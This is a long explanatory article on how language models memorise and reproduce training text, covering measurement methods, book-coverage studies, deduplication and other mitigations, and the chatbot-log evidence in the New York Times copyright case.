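Copies of a passage don't have to be exact for a model to memorise it. In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye planted artificial passages of about 100 tokens in public-domain books and fine-tuned a model on them. They then tested how well the model's probabilities separated the planted passages from similar ones it hadn't seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, passages planted once scored 0.59 and those planted ten times scored 0.90. When the researchers changed four tokens in nine of the ten copies, using different changes each time, the score was still 0.87.

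The fuller study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), expresses a near-duplicate's contribution to memorisation as a fraction of an exact copy's. Across four models, a near-duplicate with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting one random token after every 20 left a value of 0.83 in the one model tested, so that model could largely skip over the inserted tokens.

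Memorisation depended mainly on shared wording. Altered copies of a passage helped the model memorise it only slightly more when the replacement tokens kept the meaning than when they didn't. This makes sense if memorisation means making a particular sequence of tokens likely. A hundred summaries of a story would teach a model the plot but would do little to help it recite the original.

Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a large training collection from which its makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 near-duplicates in which about 10% of the tokens differed. If each near-duplicate counts for at least 0.6 of an exact copy and the contributions add up, the near-duplicates are equivalent to at least 1,800 more exact copies, so a researcher who counts only exact copies would miss most of the repetition.

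### Why rare passages get memorised

A chatbot may recite a passage that seems obscure because many passages that look rare to a reader are common in the training text. Hardly anyone reads the legal notice at the bottom of a forwarded email, and a frightening chain letter may be new to the person who sees it in a chat, but a program that collects web pages may have found thousands of slightly different copies of either. The long-tail argument in the theory section gives a reason for models to also retain details that are rare in the training text.

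Parts of a passage can also be common when the whole isn't. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised passages with others that the model had found equally easy to learn, and counted how often their eight-token fragments occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median count was about 4,700 for the memorised passages and 35 for the others. The pattern held in nearly all their datasets. (Emails were an exception, because they share so many stock phrases, but memorised emails did have more overlap when the fragments were 32 tokens long.)

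It is less clear whether distinctive passages need fewer copies to be memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results with redacted codes suggest they might, because the model memorised what it couldn't work out from the context. But a four-digit code holds only about 13 bits of information, whereas 50 surprising tokens hold hundreds. Borkar and colleagues found that memorised passages were, on average, more predictable and repetitive than the rest even before fine-tuning. The easiest passage to memorise may therefore be mostly ordinary prose with a few distinctive details, which leaves the model little to store. This guess fits both results, but neither group tested it directly.

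Some memorised passages seem to have few copies. Eichin and colleagues found examples that occurred at most five times in Pythia's training text. Such counts are hard to trust completely because a search for exact copies misses near-duplicates. Shilov and colleagues warn that this problem affects any study that relies on naturally occurring copies.

After seeing a passage only once, a model seems to retain a faint trace of it much more often than it can recall it verbatim. Earlier studies cited by Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the probability a model assigns to a passage jumps after it first trains on that passage, then slowly falls back. In Shilov and colleagues' test, a single planted copy was barely detectable. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments with screenshots, codes that a model had seen once reached a median exposure of 4.1 out of a possible 14.3, while codes seen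 twice reached 10.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) planted passages of recent web text in the training data of Pythia models and concluded that verbatim recall usually needs repetition. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, 94% of memorised passages appeared at least once in every 5 million training examples, which would mean at least 20 copies in a training run of 100 million. The other 6% were rarer, so the result doesn't rule out a model occasionally reproducing a passage that appeared only once in its training data. Larger models memorise more, and today's are far larger than Pythia. Even so, when a chatbot's reply contains a long, exact passage, the first thing to check is whether copies or near-copies exist elsewhere.

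### Predicting memorisation before fine-tuning

If memorisation depends on how common and how learnable a passage is, it should be predictable. Borkar and colleagues showed in November 2026 that memorisation during fine-tuning is largely predictable. They fine-tuned models on a million passages at a time, then recorded which passages the model could complete when given the first 50 tokens and asked for the next 50. They excluded passages that the model could recite before fine-tuning.

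They then trained a separate program to tell the two groups apart using only measurements taken from the model before fine-tuning. One measurement was how predictable the passage was to the model. For another, they trained the model on the passage for a single step, recorded how far the loss fell, and undid the change. A large drop was a good sign that the model would memorise the passage.

For a Pythia model, the program ranked a memorised passage above an unmemorised one between 90 and 99.9% of the time, depending on the type of text. In a new sample of general web text, the 1% of passages it ranked riskiest included about 95% of those the model went on to memorise. For chatbot conversations, the riskiest 1% included only 7%. However, the model memorised about 4% of all the chatbot passages, so a list that short couldn't have included most of them.

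The method needs one completed fine-tuning run to learn from, but that run can use a different dataset or a different model. It also produces many false alarms when memorisation is rare. For web text, the model memorised only about 6% of the passages that the method ranked in the riskiest 0.1%. Borkar and colleagues didn't test the first, much larger stage of training, where earlier attempts to forecast memorisation from smaller models had been unreliable.

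### Reducing memorisation during training

A company that knows which passages are risky can leave them out. Borkar and colleagues removed the riskiest 10% and again fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. To check that the benefit didn't come from using less data, they also removed a random 10% instead. The table gives the share of passages the model memorised in each case.

| Type of text | All data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
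|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |
| Books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Computer code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |

The model became at most 1.6% worse at predicting new text of the same type, by a standard measure called perplexity, and its scores on five general tests changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

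The more common remedy is to remove duplicates from the training text. Developers often delete any run of 50 or more tokens that appears verbatim elsewhere, and use approximate matching to find nearly identical documents. Shilov and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on the cleaned text did as well or better with less computing. In the best case, the model completes passages from its training text verbatim no more often than passages it has never seen, as in Morris and colleagues' test on web text.

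That test used short passages and removed every duplicate, but cleaning of real training data is less thorough. A filter that looks for exact matches of 50 tokens can miss a copy with one word changed in every 25, and that copy can still add to the model's memory of the passage. Looser matching catches more of these copies but also deletes more text that is merely similar.

Developers can also change the training itself. In 2024 Hans and colleagues proposed the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model never learns to predict them from that passage. To reproduce the passage later, it has to guess the missing tokens. Suppose training skips every fourth token, and the model guesses each of these correctly half the time. A 50-token passage contains 12 skipped tokens, so the chance of an exact copy is at most 0.5<sup>12</sup>, or about one in 4,000. The model can still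 produce a near-verbatim copy if it recovers after a wrong guess.

The method works only if training skips the same tokens in every copy of a passage, since otherwise the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another. Near-duplicates make this harder to ensure. The model also learns less from each text. Borkar and colleagues point out that the method affects all the training data, whereas their own removes only the passages the program has flagged.

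Differential privacy, the noise-adding method mentioned in the theory section, guarantees a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal of any one training example. In Carlini and colleagues' small network, it cut the exposure of a planted number from 31 to about 3 or less. However, training took 10 to 100 times as long, and the loss on new text rose from 1.17 to at least 1.26, or to about 1.6 to 1.7 in the versions with a strong guarantee. Even with too little noise for a meaningful guarantee, the network did not memorise the number. Three standard techniques for preventing a model from fitting its training data too closely had no useful effect on memorisation.

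## Tests on open models: how memorisation is measured

Anyone can download an open model, run it as often as they like and read the probability it gives to each token. For fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo, the training text is also public, so researchers can check whether it contains a passage the model produces. The formal measures of memorisation come mostly from tests on such models. These measures can give very different figures for the same model because they differ in how much of the passage the tester supplies and how exact the copy has to be.

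### With and without the true opening

The commonest test begins with a passage from the training text. The tester splits it into an opening *a* and an ending *b*, usually of 50 tokens each, gives the model the opening, and generates a continuation by greedy sampling. The passage counts as discoverable memorisation if

Gen(a) = b

where Gen(a) is the text the model writes after *a*. The share of tested passages that pass is called the extraction rate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, cite earlier studies that put it at roughly 1% for many large models.

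An ordinary user doesn't have the true openings. A training passage *x* counts as extractable memorisation if someone without the training data can write some prompt *c* for which

Gen(c) = x

This is much harder to measure, because the tester has to find prompts that produce training text and then recognise that text among the outputs. In 2021 Carlini and co-authors prompted GPT-2 with short pieces of web text and searched Google by hand for the outputs. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, or about 0.00001% of the training data.

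That rate is 100,000 times lower than the 1% from the other test. Models may rarely reproduce training text unless the prompt contains its actual opening, or they may have been doing so all along while nobody could check enough of the output to tell.

### Many tries instead of one

A greedy test gives a yes or no from a single output, whereas chatbots usually sample at random and users can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the chance *q* that the model produces the exact ending on one try. The chance that all of *n* independent tries fail is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, so

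P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

To reach a chance *p* of seeing the passage, the tester needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If a passage has a 1% chance of appearing on each try (*q* = 0.01), a 90% chance of seeing it at least once requires *n* to be at least log(0.1) / log(0.99), which is about 229.1, or 230 tries. The chance is about 50% after 69 tries and 63% after 100. The tries have to be independent and start from the same context. Asking 230 times in one long conversation wouldn't meet these conditions, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next.

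The tester can calculate *q* without running the 230 tries. They give the model the whole passage once, read the probability of each correct token, and multiply these probabilities using the chain rule.

Hayes and colleagues give an example in which greedy sampling fails to reproduce memorised text. For the first 36 tokens of an ending, the token Pythia 12B rated most likely was the correct one. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy sampling took a different one and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole ending.

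Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection. With greedy sampling, the extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B was 1.3%. When they counted every email the model could produce given enough tries, the rate was about 9%. For Pythia 12B, the two rates were 3.1% and 16.1%.

The greedy rate can also overstate what users see. Pythia 2.8B needed about 170 tries per email before the share of emails almost certain to appear reached 1.3%. The choice of measure can also change which model looks worse. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, another open model trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of tries.

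With enough tries, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails from outside the training data. They found that 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3% of the outside emails. Luck therefore explains only a small part of the result.

Several later studies count a 50-token ending as extracted only if *q* is at least 0.001. This is a demanding standard, because at least 41 of the 50 tokens must each be the most probable option at its position. Any other token has a probability of at most 0.5, and ten such tokens would bring *q* down to 0.5<sup>10</sup> or less, which is just under 0.001.

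### Copies with small differences

A copy with one changed comma fails all of these tests. Near-verbatim measures allow for this by counting edits, where the edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the chances of all the versions within a distance ε of the true ending:

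q<sub>ε</sub> = Σ<sub>v: distance(v, b) ≤ ε</sub> P(v | a)

In a test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact ending, and chances of 14.8% and 6.7% of writing two slightly different versions. Its total chance of writing the exact ending or a version within five edits of it was at least 71.6%. Greedy sampling produced one of the altered versions, so the standard test would have recorded a failure.

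There are too many possible close copies to add up the chance of each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token ending has more than a trillion versions with at most two tokens replaced. Estimating a chance of 0.001 reliably by sampling would take about 100,000 outputs per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps only the 20 most likely partial texts at each step, and added up the chances of the close copies it found. The result is a minimum because the search can miss some copies.

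The table shows how much the rules matter for one model, OLMo 2 32B, on the same sample of Wikipedia text from its training data.

| Test | Exact copy | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Chance of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest rate is about four times the lowest. The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so the matches under the looser rules weren't just ordinary prose.

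For Llama 2 70B, the near-verbatim test found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that the exact test missed. The chance of an exact copy was zero for 1,289 of them, which is possible because the software chose only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The differences were often trivial. One passage had a 78% chance of being reproduced nearly verbatim but failed the exact test because of a space after the dash in "money— that".

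Some researchers also compare meanings. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) matched outputs from OLMo 2 13B with the examples used in its chat training. One output had the same arithmetic question and answer as a training example, but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.699 on text matching, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, but 0.986 when a program compared their meanings. The researchers estimate that text matching undercounts such cases at least tenfold.

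That standard suits their question of whether a competitor could recover useful training examples from a model. It is a poor test of whether a chatbot recited a particular paragraph, because a paraphrase could pass. They chose their cut-off of 0.95 by looking at examples, so the tenfold figure partly reflects that choice.

### Searching trillions of tokens

To confirm that an output is a copy, researchers have to find it in the training text, and reading through trillions of tokens for each output would take far too long. They use a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the text. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the list contains the text from each word to the end, in alphabetical order:

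- cat saw the dog
- dog
- saw the dog
- the cat saw the dog
- the dog

Any phrase in the text must be the beginning of one of these entries. To find "the dog", the program looks at the middle entry, "saw the dog", sees that "the dog" comes later in the alphabet, and continues with the second half of the list. Each check halves what is left, so a text of a trillion tokens needs only about 40 checks. (The computer stores the positions in sorted order and not all the overlapping texts.)

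*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine of this kind for public training collections that together contain 5 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes in total. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the engine took less than 20 milliseconds on average to count the occurrences of a phrase.

Researchers also have to decide how long a match must be to count as memorised. Nasr and colleagues checked news articles written after the training collections for text that also appeared in those collections. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens. To be safe, they doubled that length and required an exact match of at least 50 tokens. They also required the matching text to have high entropy, which here means varied and hard to predict, so that a page of blank spaces or a list of consecutive numbers would not count.

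Much shorter matches are easy to find and are weak evidence of memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study that counted five-word matches, which could include a phrase like "two cups on the table". Adding up many such matches doesn't strengthen the evidence if none of them is good evidence alone.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that lets ordinary users do this kind of search. It compares a reply from an OLMo model with the model's whole training text, including the data from its chat training. For OLMo 2 32B, that text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and checking a reply of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

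OLMoTrace searches each sentence of the reply for the longest word sequences that also occur in the training text. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each sequence and keeps the sequences with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain unusual words. It keeps 23 sequences for a 450-token reply. It shows up to ten matching documents for each sequence, most relevant first.

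In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. But that sentence appears in many places, and it is far shorter than 50 tokens. The tool's developers warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the output. The tool is good for finding documents worth reading, but showing that a model memorised a passage still requires checking how long the match is and how common the wording is.

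### What open models recite without a true opening

Nasr and colleagues used a fast search to re-examine the gap between the two kinds of memorisation. They gave nine fully open base models short random snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched for matches of at least 50 tokens.

The share of output that was memorised ranged from 0.16% for GPT-Neo 1.3B to 1.44% for a RedPajama model with 7 billion parameters. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences of 50 tokens. The 2021 study of GPT-2 had confirmed only 600, so most of the old gap came from the difficulty of checking. (Many of these sequences overlap, since a copied paragraph of 100 tokens contains 51 different sequences of 50.)

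These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the figures describe base models. They show that a base model recites training text fairly often even when nobody gives it the real opening of a passage. Removing duplicate documents from Pythia's training text hardly changed the rates, which Nasr and colleagues attribute to the method not removing shorter repeated passages.

The number of different memorised passages also kept growing as the models wrote more. At first Pythia 1.4B produced more of them than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but it began to repeat itself sooner, and GPT-Neo overtook it. A short test can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

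Nasr and colleagues considered estimating the total number of memorised passages with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorised passages far more often than others.

They used a method by Good and Turing instead. In its simplest form, it uses the share of memorised outputs that have appeared only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a model has produced 1,000 memorised outputs and 400 of them appeared only once, the next has about a 40% chance of being new. Even this method undercounted badly with limited data. From the first billion tokens GPT-Neo 6B generated, it predicted about 3.6 million different memorised sequences, but they found over 30 million when they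 generated 500 times as much text.

They also checked which of 16,647 passages from GPT-Neo 6B's training text appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output. These passages had already been through the discoverable test in an earlier study.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in the output | 1,799 | 618 |
| Did not appear | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Just over 35% of the discoverable passages also appeared without their true openings. That is a lot for such a crude method, but nearly two thirds never came out. This fits the distinction between entering a passage and finishing it, since the discoverable test supplies the entry and measures only the finish. The 618 passages in the top right probably failed the discoverable test because it used greedy sampling. (About 30% of the sample was discoverable, compared with the usual 1% or so, presumably because it included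 many passages with a large number of copies.)

How often a model recites training text depends on the kind of prompt as well as the number of tries. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) scored how readily models recite training text under different prompts, relative to a test that supplies the text's true opening. In one comparison, which counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, the open model Comma scored 0.57 with no prompt, 0.07 with a generic prompt and 0.13 with a specific one. A test that supplies true openings can therefore be a poor guide to how often a model recites text in response to an ordinary request.

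### Two hundred books

Random samples of training text give an average for a whole collection, but a reader or an author usually wants to know about one work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, in a study accepted for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. They picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 to include popular titles, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

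For each book, Cooper and colleagues took a stretch of 100 tokens at the start, split it into an opening and an ending of 50 each, and calculated the chance *q* of the exact ending. They then moved ten characters forward and did it again until they reached the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 stretches. They summarised the result as coverage:

coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one ending with q ≥ τ / all characters in the book

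Even Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorised the most, had less than 2% coverage of most of the books at the usual threshold of 0.001. But it had about 96% coverage of the first Harry Potter book and had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49%, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size.

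The next table gives the coverage of the Harry Potter book at stricter thresholds. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | q at least 1% | q at least 10% | q at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

A book's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model can recite it. *Sandman Slim* was in the same collection, but its coverage was below 0.4% for every model at these thresholds. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size.

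Coverage also depends on the length of the opening. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B had about 12.5% coverage with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token ones. Low coverage in one test therefore doesn't rule out that the model has memorised more of the text.

The test keeps supplying correct text from the book, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user could get the book in one piece. Someone copying the method would already need to have much of the book, and might need up to 1,000 tries for each 50-token ending. The Harry Potter book was an exception, because the model could write nearly all of it from the first few words.

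Because memorisation varies among books, both sides in the copyright lawsuits can quote true figures. A low average for a whole collection can't rule out that a model has memorised a particular work. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of random stretches from Books3, but a model that had memorised six of 1,000 equally long books in full, and nothing from the other 994, would also average 0.6%.

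### Common phrases and incomplete collections

Even a 50-token match can be misleading if the text is standard, such as a copyright notice or the Bible verse that Phi 4 completed. Cooper and colleagues found that seven large models from different companies all completed the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations widely copied online.

One way to allow for stock phrases is to compare how likely the model finds the ending with and without its opening:

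ratio = P(ending | opening) / P(ending)

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses this ratio and sets its threshold from phrases known to be common, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". The threshold therefore depends on which phrases the tester picks, and a short list of polite business phrases may not be a good baseline for poetry or computer code.

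The opposite mistake is to miss a copy because its source isn't in the collection being searched. For models with secret training data, Nasr and colleagues searched 9 terabytes of public training text instead. When they checked 494 ChatGPT outputs by hand, they found 150 on the web but only 70 in their collection.

An incomplete collection can also distort comparisons between models. Nasr and colleagues found about 13 times as many different memorised sequences in Mistral 7B's output as in Falcon 7B's. They noted that their collection might resemble Mistral's training data more closely, but doubted that this explained the whole gap. Their doubt seems justified, because the collection included part of Falcon's training data, which should have made Falcon's copies easier to find.

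### Completing text that was removed from training

A more basic objection is that a model can complete a passage that was never in its training data in that form. To test this, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected the passages for which each model, given the 25-token opening, could produce the 25-token ending. They then deleted those exact passages from the training data, about 150,000 of them for the model with 1.6 billion parameters, and trained a new model on the rest.

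The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for a random few of these and found near-duplicates of each one that the deletion had missed. They then tried much stricter filters. The strictest removed any stretch of training text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a deleted passage, and the model trained on what remained could still complete about 1% of the deleted passages. As the filters got stricter, more of the passages that models could still complete were patterns they can work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had recreated a distinctive passage from nothing.

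They also showed that someone could exploit the gap. They took recent texts that the models were unlikely to have seen, made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, and fine-tuned models on the copies. In one version, each token had a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write the original verbatim, because different copies kept different tokens. This is direct evidence for the weakness of the goldfish loss described earlier.

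The objection is strong against using a completion to prove that a particular document was in the training data, but weaker against the claim that the model has memorised the wording. Only the predictable patterns are false alarms for that claim, because in the near-duplicate cases the model had learned the words from other copies. A user who saw one of those passages would be right to think that it came from human text in the training data.

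Cooper and colleagues' comparison with similar unseen text, mentioned in the theory section, can catch cases where a model completes a text without having memorised it. If the model gives an unseen list of Roman numerals the same high probability as one from its training data, completing the list is no evidence of memorisation. The comparison is less reliable when the two texts are less alike, and it is often hard to be sure that a text is unseen by a commercial chatbot whose training data is secret.

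A memorised passage can still be so unlikely to appear that no one would see it, so they set a separate standard for extraction. They would call a passage extractable only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of tries. At *q* = 0.01, 500 tries give a better than 99% chance of seeing the passage.

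## Deployed chatbots: how often training text appears in ordinary use and in deliberate tests

Outsiders can't test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as thoroughly as an open model. The companies keep the training text secret, and hidden instructions, chat training and sometimes a filter affect what reaches the user. For a long time researchers mostly compared the replies with public web pages. OpenAI has since had to hand over millions of real conversations in the New York Times lawsuit, and these have also been searched.

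### Ordinary writing tasks

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave eleven chat models everyday writing tasks. The models, all since replaced by newer ones, included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The 3,696 prompts included requests for a travel blog post about Rwanda, a satire about bad coffee and a tutorial on setting up a web server. None was designed to extract training text. The researchers then searched 10 terabytes of public web text, collected up to March 2022, for text from the replies.

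They counted a stretch of a reply as a match if at least 50 characters in a row appeared verbatim in the collection, and they made allowance for words that the model could have copied from the prompt. Fifty characters is about nine words. The usual threshold in tests on open models, 50 tokens, is three or four times as long. For each reply they calculated:

overlap rate = characters inside a match / all characters in the reply

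The average ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 logged conversations between real users and somewhat older chatbots, so the result doesn't depend only on the researchers' choice of prompts.

The overlap rate counts nine-word matches whether they are distinctive or ordinary, so it doesn't measure memorisation alone. GPT-4o produced "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Llama 3.1 8B produced "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which many people have written without copying anyone. The rate also misses copies of text outside the collection, including all web text from after March 2022.

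Longer matches are better evidence of memorisation, but they were much rarer. About 2.5% of the replies contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for a web server. Six of the nine longest matches that Aerni and colleagues examined contained code, although no prompt asked for code directly. In a few replies, nearly all the text matched text on the web, often because the model had joined long pieces from several sources.

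Overlap varied greatly by task. The encyclopedia articles that the models wrote had an average overlap of more than 27%, while half the short stories they wrote from prompts on a Reddit forum had no match. Their news articles about events they could have read about in training had almost twice the overlap of those about later events. This suggests that memory plays a part, though the comparison is a little unfair. The web collection had no coverage of the later events, so even an official's title or a much-quoted remark was less likely to match.

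The researchers also measured overlap in text written by people. The median was zero for human stories, explanations and film reviews, but as high as 7.5% for some models. The human average for film reviews was over 7% because some reviews were copied. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from other sites. People who write their own reviews usually don't repeat nine words in a row from the web.

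Aerni and colleagues also gave the models hidden instructions not to reproduce existing text. The average overlap fell from about 16% to about 6% for the Llama models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. The models still produced some matches of 600 to 700 characters. Such instructions can evidently change how often a model copies without changing its weights.

### Twenty million real conversations

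The New York Times case, which began with the taxi article and similar examples, has grown since 2023 to include several other news publishers and authors such as John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked the judge to decide the main questions without a trial. The filings include counts of copied text in ordinary chatbot use.

OpenAI reports in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies, a rate of 0.00012%, or one in about 830,000 conversations. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found rates ranging from 0.000002% for The Intercept to 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group of papers. The longest verbatim copies in these searches were 29 and 43 words.

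OpenAI (2026) reports that its expert searched the 20 million conversations for text from 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The company divides the 14 copies by the number of conversations to get a rate of 0.00007%. The expert searched 95 million replies from those conversations, so the rate per reply is lower, at about one in seven million.

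Microsoft's Copilot chatbot also uses OpenAI's models. Microsoft (2026) told the court that the authors had found "virtually no examples" of real replies that matched their books. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* reports 24 matching responses in 8.2 million Copilot conversations, or 0.00029%. (The repeated 24 is a coincidence.) This rate is about four times OpenAI's for books, but the experts may have defined a match differently.

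These rates all cover particular works, but a chatbot can copy from anything in its training data. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the articles in the case. If those articles average 1,000 tokens each (an invented figure), they total 6.3 billion tokens. Microsoft puts the smallest publicly disclosed training set for a leading model in 2023 at 2 trillion tokens, so the articles would be roughly 0.3% of a set that size. The search for news articles can't measure how often ChatGPT copied from the rest of its training data.

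At a rate of one copy per 830,000 conversations, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies of the publishers' articles. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models, so there could easily be many such copies that no one has noticed.

Users could probably tell where the text came from in most of the copies in the logs. The experts' opening reports listed 68 alleged copies, and OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious in 63 of them, PPC Land reports. That expert represents one side, but the conclusion is plausible because a chatbot seems most likely to quote an article or a novel when someone is already asking about it.

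### The dispute over the logs

The publishers say the 20 million conversations aren't a fair sample. In July 2026, they jointly asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, as a penalty for how the company had handled the evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

The publishers complain that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, including chats that users had deleted themselves, and that it kept deleting them after a court ordered it to stop in May 2025. About 5% of the conversations chosen for the sample were gone by the time OpenAI produced it, and the company replaced them with others. It replaced more because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put this second number at 731,402 in one passage and at "another 5%", which would be a million, in another. OpenAI had objected that keeping and handing over chats would compromise users' privacy.

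The publishers also object to redactions. The data that OpenAI handed over in December 2025 had more than 19 billion of them, added by an AI tool, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called it "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the end of the period for gathering evidence. The publishers say that many redactions remain, including some that cover their names and web addresses.

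The replacements alone are unlikely to hide a high rate. Suppose that OpenAI replaced 2 million conversations, that all 24 copies came from the other 18 million, and that the replaced conversations had ten times as many copies per conversation. They would then have contained about 27 copies, and the rate for the whole sample would be about 0.00025% instead of 0.00012%.

The effects of the other complaints are harder to measure. A search for exact text can fail if a redaction covers a name in the middle of a copied sentence. If people who use ChatGPT to read newspaper articles are more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the surviving chats will contain too few copied passages. The publishers' own low rates don't rule this out, because their experts would have been searching the same skewed sample.

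News Plaintiffs also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. That matters for their legal claims but less for memorisation, because ChatGPT can copy a paragraph from a search result without having memorised it.

The request for a penalty was still pending in September. PPC Land reports that the publishers therefore argue their claims about outputs only against Microsoft in their motion. Their arguments against OpenAI concern other stages, such as how the company acquired the articles and trained on them. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, Axios expected the judge, Sidney Stein, to rule in the following months on whether the case should go to trial.

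### Filters, and the conversations from before the filter

The logs record what ChatGPT showed its users, which may differ from what its model would have written. OpenAI told the court that it removes duplicates from the training text, adjusts the training to discourage memorisation, and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. As a last safeguard, it checks replies with an output filter as the model writes them.

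Checking each reply against trillions of words would take too long, so OpenAI uses a compact data structure called a Bloom filter. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a piece of text, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new piece of text, it calculates the positions in the same way. If any of the bits is still 0, the text was never added. If they are all 1, the text is probably in the filter, but other texts may have happened to set the same bits. With *m* bits, *n* stored texts and *k* hash functions, the chance of such a false alarm is about

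(1 − e<sup>−kn/m</sup>)<sup>k</sup>

With ten bits per stored text and seven hash functions, it is about 0.8%. A million pieces of text would then need little more than a megabyte, which is why the check can keep up with the chatbot. (These settings are an illustration and not OpenAI's.)

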